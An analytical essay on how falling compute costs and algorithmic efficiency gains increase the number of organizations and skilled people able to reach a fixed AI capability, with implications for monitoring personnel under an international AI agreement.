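# How falling compute requirements enlarge the workforce able to reach a fixed AI capability

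## How cheaper training could widen the group an agreement must watch

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) could set a level of capability that nobody may reach without permission, list the people able to reach it, and monitor them. Some proposals come close to this. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would limit both training and research, and check the research limits partly through interviews and whistleblowers. But the cost of reaching a fixed level falls over time, because better methods and data reduce the computing a developer needs for a given result, and cheaper hardware reduces the price of that computing. A system that only a few companies could build in one year may be within reach of many more some years later, and the list would then be out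 of date even if nobody on it had changed jobs or broken a rule.

Negotiators would therefore need to know whether the monitored group must grow every year and, if so, whether monitoring can keep pace. They can't answer either question from the falling cost of training alone, because cheaper training may change how many people a project needs as well as how many organizations can afford one.

### Compute and the making of a model

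Compute is the computing used to train or run an AI model. It is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. The speed of a chip or cluster of chips is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Running at that speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take one such chip roughly a thousand years, or 10,000 of them a little over five weeks. A small cluster can thus reach the same total as a large one if it runs for long enough, which is why some proposals limit the size of clusters as well as training runs.

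According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first pre-train a model by feeding it enormous amounts of text, images or other data and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it has picked up general patterns. They then refine this base model in post-training, for instance by fine-tuning it on examples from one field or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. Pre-training has usually taken most of the compute, although models that learn to reason step by step need more in post-training. The report calls post-training "moderately compute-intensive and highly labour-intensive", so a fall in compute costs need not bring an equal fall in the labour required.

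Inference, or running the finished model to answer questions, needs far less hardware at any one time than training does. Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that governments would find it easier to restrict training than use, because a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a single cluster of a few chips.

Compute, algorithms and data can partly replace one another. A more efficient training method or a cleaner, better chosen dataset reaches the same result in fewer operations. A developer can also improve performance by letting a finished model work longer on each question, which uses inference compute instead of training compute. Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, saves even more compute, but the stronger model must already exist. That condition matters little to a company trying to lead the field but a great deal to an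 agreement about a fixed level, because once anyone has reached the level and others can query the model, latecomers have a shortcut that the pioneer lacked.

The substitution also explains why the choice of threshold matters. A capability threshold applies an agreement's rules at a fixed level of ability, such as a benchmark score or a dangerous skill, while a compute threshold applies them at a fixed amount of training compute, such as 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler favor compute as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas testing capability requires a model. But algorithmic progress lowers the training compute needed for a given capability each year, so a run just under a fixed compute threshold yields an increasingly capable model. To keep covering the same capability, authorities have to lower the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note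 in *How to Catch a GPU* that this makes more actors able to break the agreement and makes enforcement more expensive.

### Watching people as well as chips

People-based monitoring verifies compliance through interviews, employment tracking, auditors embedded in companies, and channels for whistleblowers. Most of these tools have precedents in other fields. Scher (2026) mentions in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have an explicit right to interview a facility's staff, and that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Of the eight AI proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five include protection for whistleblowers, but only two include monitoring of researchers' employment, and Scher is the first author of both.

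Scher's main reason for monitoring people as well as chips is that controls on chips leave algorithms and data free to improve. Chips seem easier to monitor because they are physical, expensive and made by few companies. But an agreement meant to last would also have to restrict some research, which is hard to observe. Many useful experiments run on clusters so small that Scher knows of no method that could reliably find them all, so the researchers themselves are one of the few things left to check.

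Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give more practical reasons. Interviews and whistleblower programs need no new hardware, so states could start them at short notice, while engineers still have to build or stress-test many of the devices that would monitor chips. The two approaches also protect each other. A government that wanted to tamper with monitored chips would need engineers, any of whom might reveal the plan.

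All of this depends on large groups finding it hard to keep secrets, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge. A violator can remove much of this advantage by using a few carefully chosen and closely watched people. Koopmanschap and Barten add that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. Cheaper training could thus weaken the monitoring of people at the same time as it makes chips harder to find. Baker and colleagues see one exception: a project spread over thousands of consumer computers would evade devices designed for AI chips but would probably involve many accomplices.

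### From a lower compute requirement to more inspections

The worry that monitoring will fall behind depends on four assumptions: the compute required for the capability falls, more organizations can then afford it, those organizations need some number of skilled staff, and inspectors must cover those staff. Any of these assumptions could be weaker than it looks.

In the past, the compute requirement fell while researchers could work and publish freely, and an agreement might change that. Researchers need compute to test new methods, so limits on compute may also slow algorithmic progress, as Barnett argued in an earlier paper, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). A ban on some kinds of research might slow it further. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the size of that effect to future work. The historical rate of decline is therefore better evidence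 of how fast the requirement will fall before an agreement than after it.

An actor who can pay for a training run may still be unable to carry it out. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use the term "access effect" for the rise in the number of actors who can reach a fixed level of capability as its cost falls. They add in a footnote that large training runs are a hard engineering problem and that compute without talented researchers does not guarantee success. Developers also differ in know-how, and according to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), they vary widely in how much compute they need for the same capability. A newcomer may need far more compute than the least anyone has needed, at least until the more efficient methods spread.

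AI systems already do part of the engineering, and Baker and colleagues expect that automation could reduce the number of people a project needs, though some would probably remain as managers, overseers, or builders and maintainers of data centers.

The number of people inspectors must then cover depends partly on how the agreement legally defines covered personnel, the people subject to registration, interviews or employment monitoring. Negotiators could define them narrowly, as the technical staff of declared companies, or broadly, as everyone with the relevant skills. The narrow definition would keep the work manageable but miss the newcomers whom cheaper training brings in, while the broad one would include many people who don't intend to build anything. Neither definition reaches researchers who move to a country that refuses to take part, a gap that Barnett raises.

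### Organizations, teams and the capable workforce

Three quantities are easy to confuse. The first is the number of organizations able to reach the capability. The second is the minimum team, meaning the smallest group that could reach it with the tools, knowledge and compute available at a given date. The third is the capable workforce, meaning everyone who could serve on a minimum team that has access to the needed compute.

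The number of organizations able to reach a capability can rise while the minimum team each one needs shrinks. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten organizations can reach a capability and each needs at least 400 people. Some years later, 100 organizations can reach it and each needs at least 30. Staffing one minimum team in each organization would then take 3,000 people, down from 4,000. An inspectorate's workload would fall if it mostly interviewed members of those teams, but would grow about tenfold if it mostly found projects, negotiated access and placed an auditor in each.

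The capable workforce need not change with either number. It includes people who work on something else but could join such a project, and it can grow without anyone learning anything new. For example, an engineer with the right skills at a university with a modest cluster joins it once the compute requirement falls to what the cluster can deliver. Better tools also enlarge it by letting less specialized people fill roles that once required rare experience. Automation could eventually make the idea of a capable workforce meaningless. Scher expects that once AI systems are good enough at AI research, most of that research will need only compute, rather than both compute and human experts as it does today. Almost anyone with the chips and such a system would then count as capable, and a register of experts would miss most of them.

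Smaller teams also give inspectors fewer people to interview and a lower chance that any of them will disclose the project. If each of *n* members of a secret project independently has probability *p* of disclosing it, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one percent, again an invented figure, that probability is about 95 percent for a project of 300 people and less than 10 percent for a project of ten. The real gap would probably be wider, because an organizer can vet ten people far more thoroughly than 300.

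### What different kinds of evidence can show

No single kind of evidence covers the whole chain. Laboratory experiments come closest to showing what causes the compute requirement to fall, because researchers train models with and without a given method and compare the compute each version needs. They can seldom afford to do this at the scale of the largest models, and Scher cites practitioners who report that many ideas that do well in small experiments scale poorly. Records of released models cover large systems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes two ways to read them, as less compute for the same capability or as more capability for the same compute. The first reading is the relevant one for a fixed capability threshold. These records don't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data and distillation. This is a problem for anyone studying algorithms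 but matters less to an inspector, who needs to know how little compute someone needs to reach the threshold by any route. A more serious weakness is that a benchmark score may be a poor measure of the dangerous skill that worries negotiators.

An economic model can show whether the number of able organizations should rise or fall, and under what assumptions, but not how many there are. Cheaper replications of older AI models are more concrete evidence, since each one proves that a particular team succeeded on a particular budget. But those teams knew the goal was reachable and often had a published recipe, and teams that fail have less reason to write up the attempt.

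Staffing records are the most direct evidence about team size, and they are easy to misread. A contributor list names the people a company chose to credit, who may be many more than it needed. But Baker and colleagues warn that companies define contributors inconsistently and probably leave out employees such as those who build and maintain data centers. Tests of AI systems on engineering tasks suggest which parts of the work people could hand over to AI. They are much weaker evidence of whether a team could do without the person who used to do a given part, since that person may also have been the one who noticed when a training run was going wrong.

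Legal texts define who is covered on paper. The record of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, shows how a working inspectorate has coped with a growing load. But nuclear inspectors mainly track materials and sites, while an AI agreement would also have to track what people know how to do. Head counts of AI researchers and engineers give the size of a group on a particular date, under a particular definition. How many of those people could reach a given capability depends on how much compute it requires by then and who can obtain that much.

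## An economic model of who can reach a fixed capability

Pilz and colleagues relate spending on training compute to the performance of the finished model through a quantity they call compute investment efficiency. It combines the price performance of hardware, *f*_h (how many operations a dollar buys), with algorithmic efficiency, *f*_a (how good a model those operations produce). An investment of *i* dollars buys a compute budget *b* = *f*_h(*i*), and training with that budget produces a model with performance *p* = *f*_a(*b*). Performance as a function of money is therefore *p* = *f*_a(*f*_h(*i*)). Both functions rise over time, so the same sum buys a better model each year, provided the developer has enough data.

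Performance here means something directly measurable, such as accuracy on test data. A capability is something the AI model can do in the real world, such as solving a coding problem. In the simplest example, a capability appears once performance passes a certain level.

To show how fast costs can fall, they cite the price of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. The price fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Better hardware and algorithms together produced this drop of at least 200-fold, or about 3.8-fold a year. Their evidence on language models is thinner. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

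### Why leaders stay ahead while older capabilities spread

When the cost of reaching a given capability falls, more actors can afford to reach it (the access effect), and each actor can reach a higher capability with the same budget (the performance effect). On a graph of performance against investment, a single shift of the curve produces both effects. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, had already described both for methods that need less data.

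Pilz and colleagues give the example of a large investor trying to advance the field, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first, none of them can reach some capability X. The large investor reaches it after one round of efficiency gains, the company after a second, and the individual after a third. By then the large investor is well past X, because each round also improved its performance. The biggest spenders therefore reach new capabilities first, though none of these stays exclusive to them for long.

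The lead can shrink where performance on a task has a ceiling. Classifiers of handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so extra spending now gains almost nothing and smaller actors have caught up. In other fields, a small lead may be very valuable. In algorithmic trading, for example, a slightly faster system can take most of the profit.

Because dangerous capabilities would probably appear first in the models of a few large investors, governments can address the most severe risks by overseeing those investors, but only until others catch up. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call this interval a "critical period" and expect it to be short. During this period, developers would test their models and share what they find with governments, which could then prepare defenses, such as screening orders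 for synthetic DNA. If a capability favors attackers too strongly for defenses to work, governments may have to restrict its spread.

Pilz and colleagues also consider a pause agreed among developers, which they think would probably work only while few actors have the capability. As the access effect brought in more actors, a long pause would need global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and even that might not give full control.

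### How fast the number of able organizations could grow

The slopes of this model's curves are not based on measurements, so the curves show the direction of change but not its speed. A simple formula can illustrate what the speed depends on, though it is not a finding of Pilz and colleagues.

Suppose that the number of organizations able to spend at least *C* dollars on a training run is proportional to *C*^(−*a*). The exponent *a* describes how quickly the field thins out as the price rises. If *a* is 1, halving the cost doubles the number of organizations that can pay. If *a* is 0.5, the cost must fall to a quarter to have the same effect. Now let the cost of a fixed capability fall by a factor *g* every year. After *t* years it is *C*/*g*^*t*, and the number of able organizations is proportional to

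(*C*/*g*^*t*)^(−*a*) = *C*^(−*a*) × *g*^(*at*).

The number therefore grows by a factor of *g*^*a* a year.

In early 2025, the research institute Epoch AI gave a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed as the best available estimate for language models. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts the yearly gain in hardware price performance at 1.3-fold. Multiplying the two gives *g* = 3.9. If *a* = 0.5, the number of able organizations roughly doubles each year, and ten would become about 300 in five years. If *a* = 1, the number grows 3.9-fold a year, and ten would become about 9,000 over the same period. An inspectorate planning its staff would therefore need an estimate of *a* about as much as one of *g*.

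The formula assumes a power law, a pattern common among very unequal quantities. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, uses the sizes of American cities as an example. It is uncertain whether AI budgets follow one. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, found it unclear which standard distribution, if any, fits the training compute of released models.

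### How unevenly compute is spread

Counts of models by training compute are the nearest substitute for a list of what each organization could spend on a training run, which nobody publishes. For 2023, Kumar and Manning report 54 notable models above 10^23 FLOP, 19 above 10^24 and four above 10^25. If each model represented one organization, and all of them paid the same price for compute, *a* would be about 0.45 between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP and 0.7 between 10^24 and 10^25.

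However, smaller models are badly undercounted, because a model only qualifies as notable if it is highly cited, expensive, widely used or otherwise significant. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable. Comparing those 324 models with the roughly 30 above 10^25 FLOP that Kumar and Manning mention for April 2025 gives an *a* of about 0.5.

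Counting models is still a poor way to count organizations. A large company may train a dozen small models, which inflates the count at the lower levels and makes *a* look too high. The data also omit banks, universities and government ministries that could afford a modest training run but have never wanted one. There must be far more such organizations at low prices than at high ones, so leaving them out makes *a* look too low, and this error is probably the larger of the two. A value of 0.5 is thus a reasonable starting point, but these counts don't rule out 1.

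Data on who owns AI chips point to a higher value of *a*, but only among the largest owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google held roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five largest American cloud and internet companies held over 70 percent. If holdings among those five followed the power law above, the two shares would imply an *a* of about 1.5. These holdings are weak evidence about the thousands of smaller owners, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* groups a significant minority of compute under "Other" without fully breaking it down. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), covers about 500 large systems, but only 10 to 20 percent of total capacity. Coverage is so uneven, with half of Meta's capacity included and none of Apple's, that they decline to compare individual companies.

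Organizations can also use compute they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies. An organization with money but no chips could do the same, unless the agreement required cloud companies to check their customers. Epoch AI estimates that the five companies' share of the world total rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent in late 2025. This need not have reduced the number of organizations able to obtain some fixed amount, because when the total is growing fast, the amount everyone else owns can grow even as their share shrinks.

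### When skilled people become the limit

Training the ImageNet classifier cost $5 in 2021. A further fall to $1 would let hardly anyone new train it, because those who still can't lack the skill rather than the money. The same would happen with a more demanding capability once its cost fell far enough, and *g*^*a* would then stop describing the growth in the number of people able to reach it.

An organization needs a minimum team as well as a budget. If *S* skilled people are available and each project needs at least *m* of them, no more than *S*/*m* projects can run at once, however cheap compute becomes. As an invented example, suppose that ten organizations can pay for the capability today and that their number doubles every year, while there are enough skilled people for 100 teams and that supply grows by 20 percent a year. Money limits the number of projects for about four and a half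 years. After that, the supply of skilled people is the limit, so the number of possible projects grows by 20 percent a year instead of doubling. After ten years, there would be money for about 10,000 projects but enough skilled people for only about 600.

That ceiling would rise faster if the minimum team shrank. If better tools cut *m* by a quarter each year in the same example, the number of possible teams would grow by 60 percent a year rather than 20 percent.

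The cost of skilled labor slows growth even before the supply runs out. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues note that research staff account for a substantial and rising share of the cost of AI development. Suppose a project spends $60 million on compute and $40 million on staff. If compute becomes 3.9 times cheaper in a year and wages stay the same, the total falls from $100 million to about $55 million. After three years it is about $41 million, nearly all of it wages. Further progress in chips or algorithms then saves almost nothing unless it also reduces the labor needed.

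For an agreement that monitors people, the size of the capable workforce matters more than the number of projects. This workforce grows quickly only until nearly everyone with the skills has access to enough compute. A register of covered personnel might therefore have to expand very fast for some years and then much more slowly.

The limit on projects applies only to those running at the same time, so it is less reassuring than it may seem. A thousand organizations might each be able to hire one of the hundred possible teams, though not all at once. Inspectors looking for a single secret project would have to treat all thousand as candidates.

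### Rising demand and closed methods

In the basic model, every actor's budget stays constant, all actors benefit equally from better methods and hardware, and nobody can use an AI model that someone else trained. Pilz and colleagues relax each of these assumptions.

Budgets have also grown. OpenAI reportedly spent up to $100 million on GPT-4, compared with about $4.6 million on GPT-3 three years earlier. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Such increases widen the leaders' advantage, but they don't add to the number of organizations able to reach a fixed capability, because the leaders can already reach it. Budget growth adds to that number only when it occurs among organizations still below the required sum. If those organizations' budgets grow by a factor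 *h* a year, the number able to reach the capability grows by (*gh*)^*a*, which is faster than in the simple formula that assumes constant budgets.

Kumar and Manning's forecasts suggest that growing budgets and better hardware have a large effect even without algorithmic progress. They projected that the number of models above 10^25 FLOP would rise from 23 at the end of 2024 to 165 at the end of 2028, with the yearly growth factor falling from about 2 to 1.4. A count of models above a fixed capability would also have to include the effect of better algorithms.

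Algorithmic progress could also raise demand for chips, making them more expensive and keeping smaller buyers out. In the same early 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that such progress tends to increase total spending on compute, because it makes very large training runs more worthwhile and AI services more attractive to buy. Chip demand still exceeded supply in November 2026. But the price of compute would have to triple every year to cancel a threefold yearly fall in the requirement. If compute became 20 percent more expensive each year instead of cheaper, *g* would be 2.5, and with *a* = 0.5 the number of able organizations would still grow about tenfold in five years. Smaller actors can also rent from a large pool of compute, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute is probably not used by the frontier developers.

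Secrecy could slow this growth more. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. A method that stays inside one company lowers the cost only for that company. If outsiders' costs fell by a factor of 2 a year rather than 3.9, the number of organizations able to reach the capability would grow by about 40 percent a year at *a* = 0.5, or nearly sixfold in five years.

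Closed methods do leak, and others rediscover them. Pilz and colleagues think that efficiency gains now spread mainly through employees who change companies. Employment tracking is therefore useful for more than finding secret projects, since one well-informed engineer who changes jobs could lower the compute requirement for a whole organization. Tracking would not help if a developer published its model's weights or a thief stole them, because the recipient would have the capability without paying for the original training run.

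### Leading the field and reaching a fixed level

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether laboratories with about a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference through efficiency. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The paper's argument seems to count against the spread of capabilities.

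Scarcity can push a poorer laboratory toward efficient methods, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has invented several. But most compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments, where rich laboratories have the advantage. Some advances, including the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, are scale-dependent improvements, which save more compute in larger runs. Rich laboratories can also outbid poor ones for talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Copying helps poorer laboratories, but ideas and staff also flow to the rich ones. Distillation helps poorer laboratories more, though probably not enough to close a tenfold gap. The essay therefore concludes that new methods favor compute-rich laboratories at least as much as poor ones, and that the poor probably can't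 fully catch up.

This argument is convincing about who leads, which is the essay's question, but it is much weaker against the access effect. If a new method makes everyone's training 3.9 times cheaper each year, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's budget still has only a tenth. Yet it can reach today's leading capability in about 1.7 years, because 3.9^1.7 is roughly 10. The leader will have advanced by then, but that doesn't change whether the smaller laboratory can reach a fixed capability.

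The essay illustrates the difference with a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with little public information. On one measure of accuracy, the team's system scored about 80 percent, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2. The team had not caught up with the leader, but it would have reached the threshold if an agreement had set one at 80 percent.

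Supercomputers show the same pattern. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found that the performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025, while that of the leading government and university systems grew 1.9-fold. If the compute needed for a fixed capability also fell threefold a year, the performance of the leading public systems relative to that requirement would have grown 5.7-fold a year. At that rate, if the leading public system were 100 times too small, a successor would be large enough in under three years, even though the companies' relative lead would have grown about two and a half times.

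*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this distinction. It compares a developer whose compute budget grows exponentially with one whose budget is fixed, while both benefit from better hardware and algorithms. On any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test, the gap between the two eventually shrinks to zero. On a measure without a limit, the gap generally persists unless the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The two developers' models can therefore converge in their chance of completing a one-hour task while diverging in the length of task they can complete. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) had predicted convergence more generally, based on diminishing returns to compute. A capability threshold is a measure with an upper limit, because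 exceeding it counts the same as reaching it.

Rich laboratories' advantages can still delay the spread. A scale-dependent improvement saves less in a small run than in a large one, so a newcomer's costs may fall more slowly than the leader's. If the richest companies also employ most of the people with rare skills, fewer outsiders can assemble a minimum team. Fogelson and colleagues accept that secret methods could slow convergence substantially, but in their model it continues as long as shared progress doesn't stop altogether. They also warn that the gap can widen for a long time before it narrows.

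Some dangers have no natural threshold. The harm from automated hacking, for example, may depend on how many targets an attacker can reach, how fast the attack is, and whether it can adapt to an active defender. The leaders' advantage still matters for these dangers, and an agreement that covered only a fixed level of hacking skill would miss part of the risk.

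## Laboratory experiments on algorithmic efficiency

The projection that the number of organizations able to reach a fixed capability will grow from ten to about 300 in five years assumes that algorithmic progress cuts the compute requirement threefold a year at every level of capability. Controlled experiments can test this assumption. In small training runs, the methods tested so far account for much slower progress, perhaps 1.6-fold a year. Researchers disagree about how well these results apply to large runs.

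### How to measure the gain from a method

Experimenters choose a target, usually a level of loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. They then change one part of the training recipe and compare how much compute each version needs to reach the target. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) defines this ratio as the method's compute-equivalent gain, so a method that halves the compute needed for a given loss has a gain of 2.

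Loss changes more smoothly than test scores, so even small runs allow clear comparisons. But loss depends on the text used to measure it, and experimenters normally train every version on the same dataset. Most of these experiments therefore don't measure the gains from better data.

A single number can't fully describe a method's efficiency gain if the gain varies with the size of the run, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the gain as a function *f* of compute. If a developer needs *C* operations with the old method, the new one reaches the same performance with *C*/*f*(*C*). A constant *f* means the method saves the same proportion of compute in every run. An improvement is scale-dependent if *f* rises with *C*. For example, it might save half the compute in a run of 10^15 FLOP and 99 percent in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

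### Why single gains don't multiply

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain that estimate. Unless otherwise stated, the figures here come from the November 2026 revision of their paper.

They began with a tiny Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. The largest gain, 1.87, came from applying normalization, which keeps the signals inside the network at a steady size, earlier in each layer. A newer optimizer, the rule for adjusting the parameters during training, gave a gain of 1.67. A newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44, and a newer activation function gave 1.17. Different schedules for the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is, changed efficiency by less than 5 percent.

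These gains did not multiply when combined, as they would if they were independent. When the researchers reverted four components at once, to approximate an early Transformer, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, whereas multiplication predicted 3.55. They also compared the modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that reads text one word at a time, and measured a gain of 7.9, whereas multiplication predicted 21.7. Their explanation is that parts designed for one system work badly in another, so removing a single part makes it look more valuable than it is. These measurements come from lines fitted through many runs. Individual training curves would give 2.7 instead of 1.33 and 5.9 instead of 7.9, both still below the predictions.

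The researchers then multiplied in estimates from other papers for changes they hadn't tested: 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text; 3 for better datasets; and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into units. This brought the total to 76, still about 290 times too small to explain the 22,000.

### Gains that appear in large runs

To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, up to about 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each family:

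loss = 1.9 + *A* × *C*^(−*α*).

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The exponent *α* describes how fast the rest shrinks as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows that an LSTM needs compute proportional to *C*^(0.093/0.067), or about *C*^1.39, to match a Transformer trained with *C* operations. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as *C*^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. The early-style Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, so nearly all of the steepening came from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers rather than from later refinements.

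Developers also changed how they divide compute between a larger model and more training text. Under a rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, most of any extra compute went into a larger model, with model size growing as *C*^0.73 and the amount of text as *C*^0.27, where *C* is compute. The "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, named after a DeepMind model, has the two grow at similar rates. Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla paper's formula for loss to calculate the benefit of the new rule, rather than training new models. Their equation gives almost no gain at 10^19 FLOP, a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10^22 (the scale they use for 2023) and a more than 40-fold gain at 10^25.

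Extrapolated to that 2023 scale, the move from LSTMs to Transformers trained under Kaplan's rule yields a 352-fold gain. Multiplying this by 3.7 for the Chinchilla rule and 2.6 for everything else gives a total of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The researchers compare the gains on a logarithmic scale because they multiply, and the two scale-dependent changes, the move to Transformers and the Chinchilla rule, make up 88 percent of the total on that scale. The remaining 6.5-fold gap to 22,000 could come from better data, methods they didn't examine, or errors in the exponents.

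The total has changed with each revision. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues submitted to the machine-learning conference ICML gave 6,930 for the same period, with close to 90 percent from scale-dependent changes. The figure in the first version, extrapolated to a larger run, was more than 20,000. The scale-dependent share has been much more stable than the total, but it is based on the same small experiments.

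Scale dependence also explains how a single invention can look like years of steady progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives an example in which the Transformer is *N* times more efficient than the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10*N* times more efficient at the scale of 2025. Anyone who kept comparing new models with LSTMs would record another tenfold improvement over those seven years, even if nobody had changed the algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models improves by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers, over which they assume a constant twofold gain.

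Some methods even make small models worse. Two variants of attention, the mechanism a Transformer uses to relate words to one another, were designed to save compute. In GPT-2-style models with about 50 million parameters, they needed 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as standard attention to reach the same loss. With about 110 million parameters, the difference had almost disappeared. Researchers call such methods compute-dependent and distinguish them from compute-independent methods, which should help at any scale. But three supposedly compute-independent methods had a combined gain of 3.5 in the smaller model and only 1.8 in the larger one. Two model sizes this close together can't establish a trend for either group.

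### Tuning and extrapolation

The obvious weakness of the LSTM result is how far it is extrapolated. Epoch AI pointed out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, while the first version of the paper drew conclusions about 10^23 FLOP. The current version stops at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, still about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM data. The experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips, which date from 2017.

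Small errors in an exponent produce very large errors over such a distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The move to Transformers and the Chinchilla rule accounted for most of the gain throughout this range. The claim that a few scale-dependent changes dominated is therefore more reliable than any particular yearly rate.

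The exponents could also be wrong because of poor tuning. Every design needs suitable settings at every size, and researchers have spent years finding them for Transformers but much less time on large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each design across a range of sizes, and found that a two-layer LSTM did worse than a single-layer one. They acknowledge that a more extensive search might find LSTMs that scale better.

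Research on optimizers shows that an apparent effect of scale can come from tuning. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) compared ten optimizers and found that the advantage of the best kind over the standard AdamW shrank from 1.4-fold in models of 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a different rule to adjust the settings for each model size, and found that the advantage of three such optimizers stayed near 1.4-fold from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage vanished quickly only when the settings were scaled incorrectly. Similarly, a badly tuned LSTM would make the Transformer's advantage seem to grow faster with scale than it really does.

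Gundlach and colleagues may err in the other direction on mixture-of-experts models, to which they assign a constant gain of about 2 based on earlier studies. The experiments in *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) suggest that the gain grows with compute and could exceed 7 at 10^22 FLOP in a well-chosen design. If so, scale-dependent changes account for more than 88 percent of past progress.

Data on released models can't yet show whether the compute requirement falls faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had too few models to test this, so it assumed the same rate for both.

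### Speedruns and better data

Competitions provide a record of progress at a single scale. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in 2024, contestants try to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contestants document each record in detail, and the data stay the same. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach used AI tools to estimate the compute behind each record. Measured from GPT-2 in 2019, the compute needed fell 1.61-fold a year, or about 30-fold by 2026. Nearly all the time saved during the competition came from using fewer operations. Faster software contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

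This is very close to the 1.58-fold a year that Gundlach derives from the laboratory experiments for models of about 10^18 FLOP, but the match is partly a coincidence. The laboratory figure covers 2012 to 2023 and comes largely from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, while the speedrun starts from a model that was already a Transformer. For 2019 to 2023, the years covered by both, the experiments imply a total gain of 2.85-fold, compared with 6.77-fold from the speedrun. Gundlach suspects that some of the contestants' tricks work only at one model size or on this particular task, and that the laboratory work also missed some real innovations. A separate track for models of about 350 million parameters shows similar gains, which fits the view that most methods don't depend strongly on scale, though the two sizes are again close together.

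Including better text and better use of it raises Gundlach's estimate of the improvement to about 2.2-fold a year. That figure depends on uncertain reports of how OpenAI trained GPT-2, and on a test of everyday reasoning that the newer text may prepare models for unusually well.

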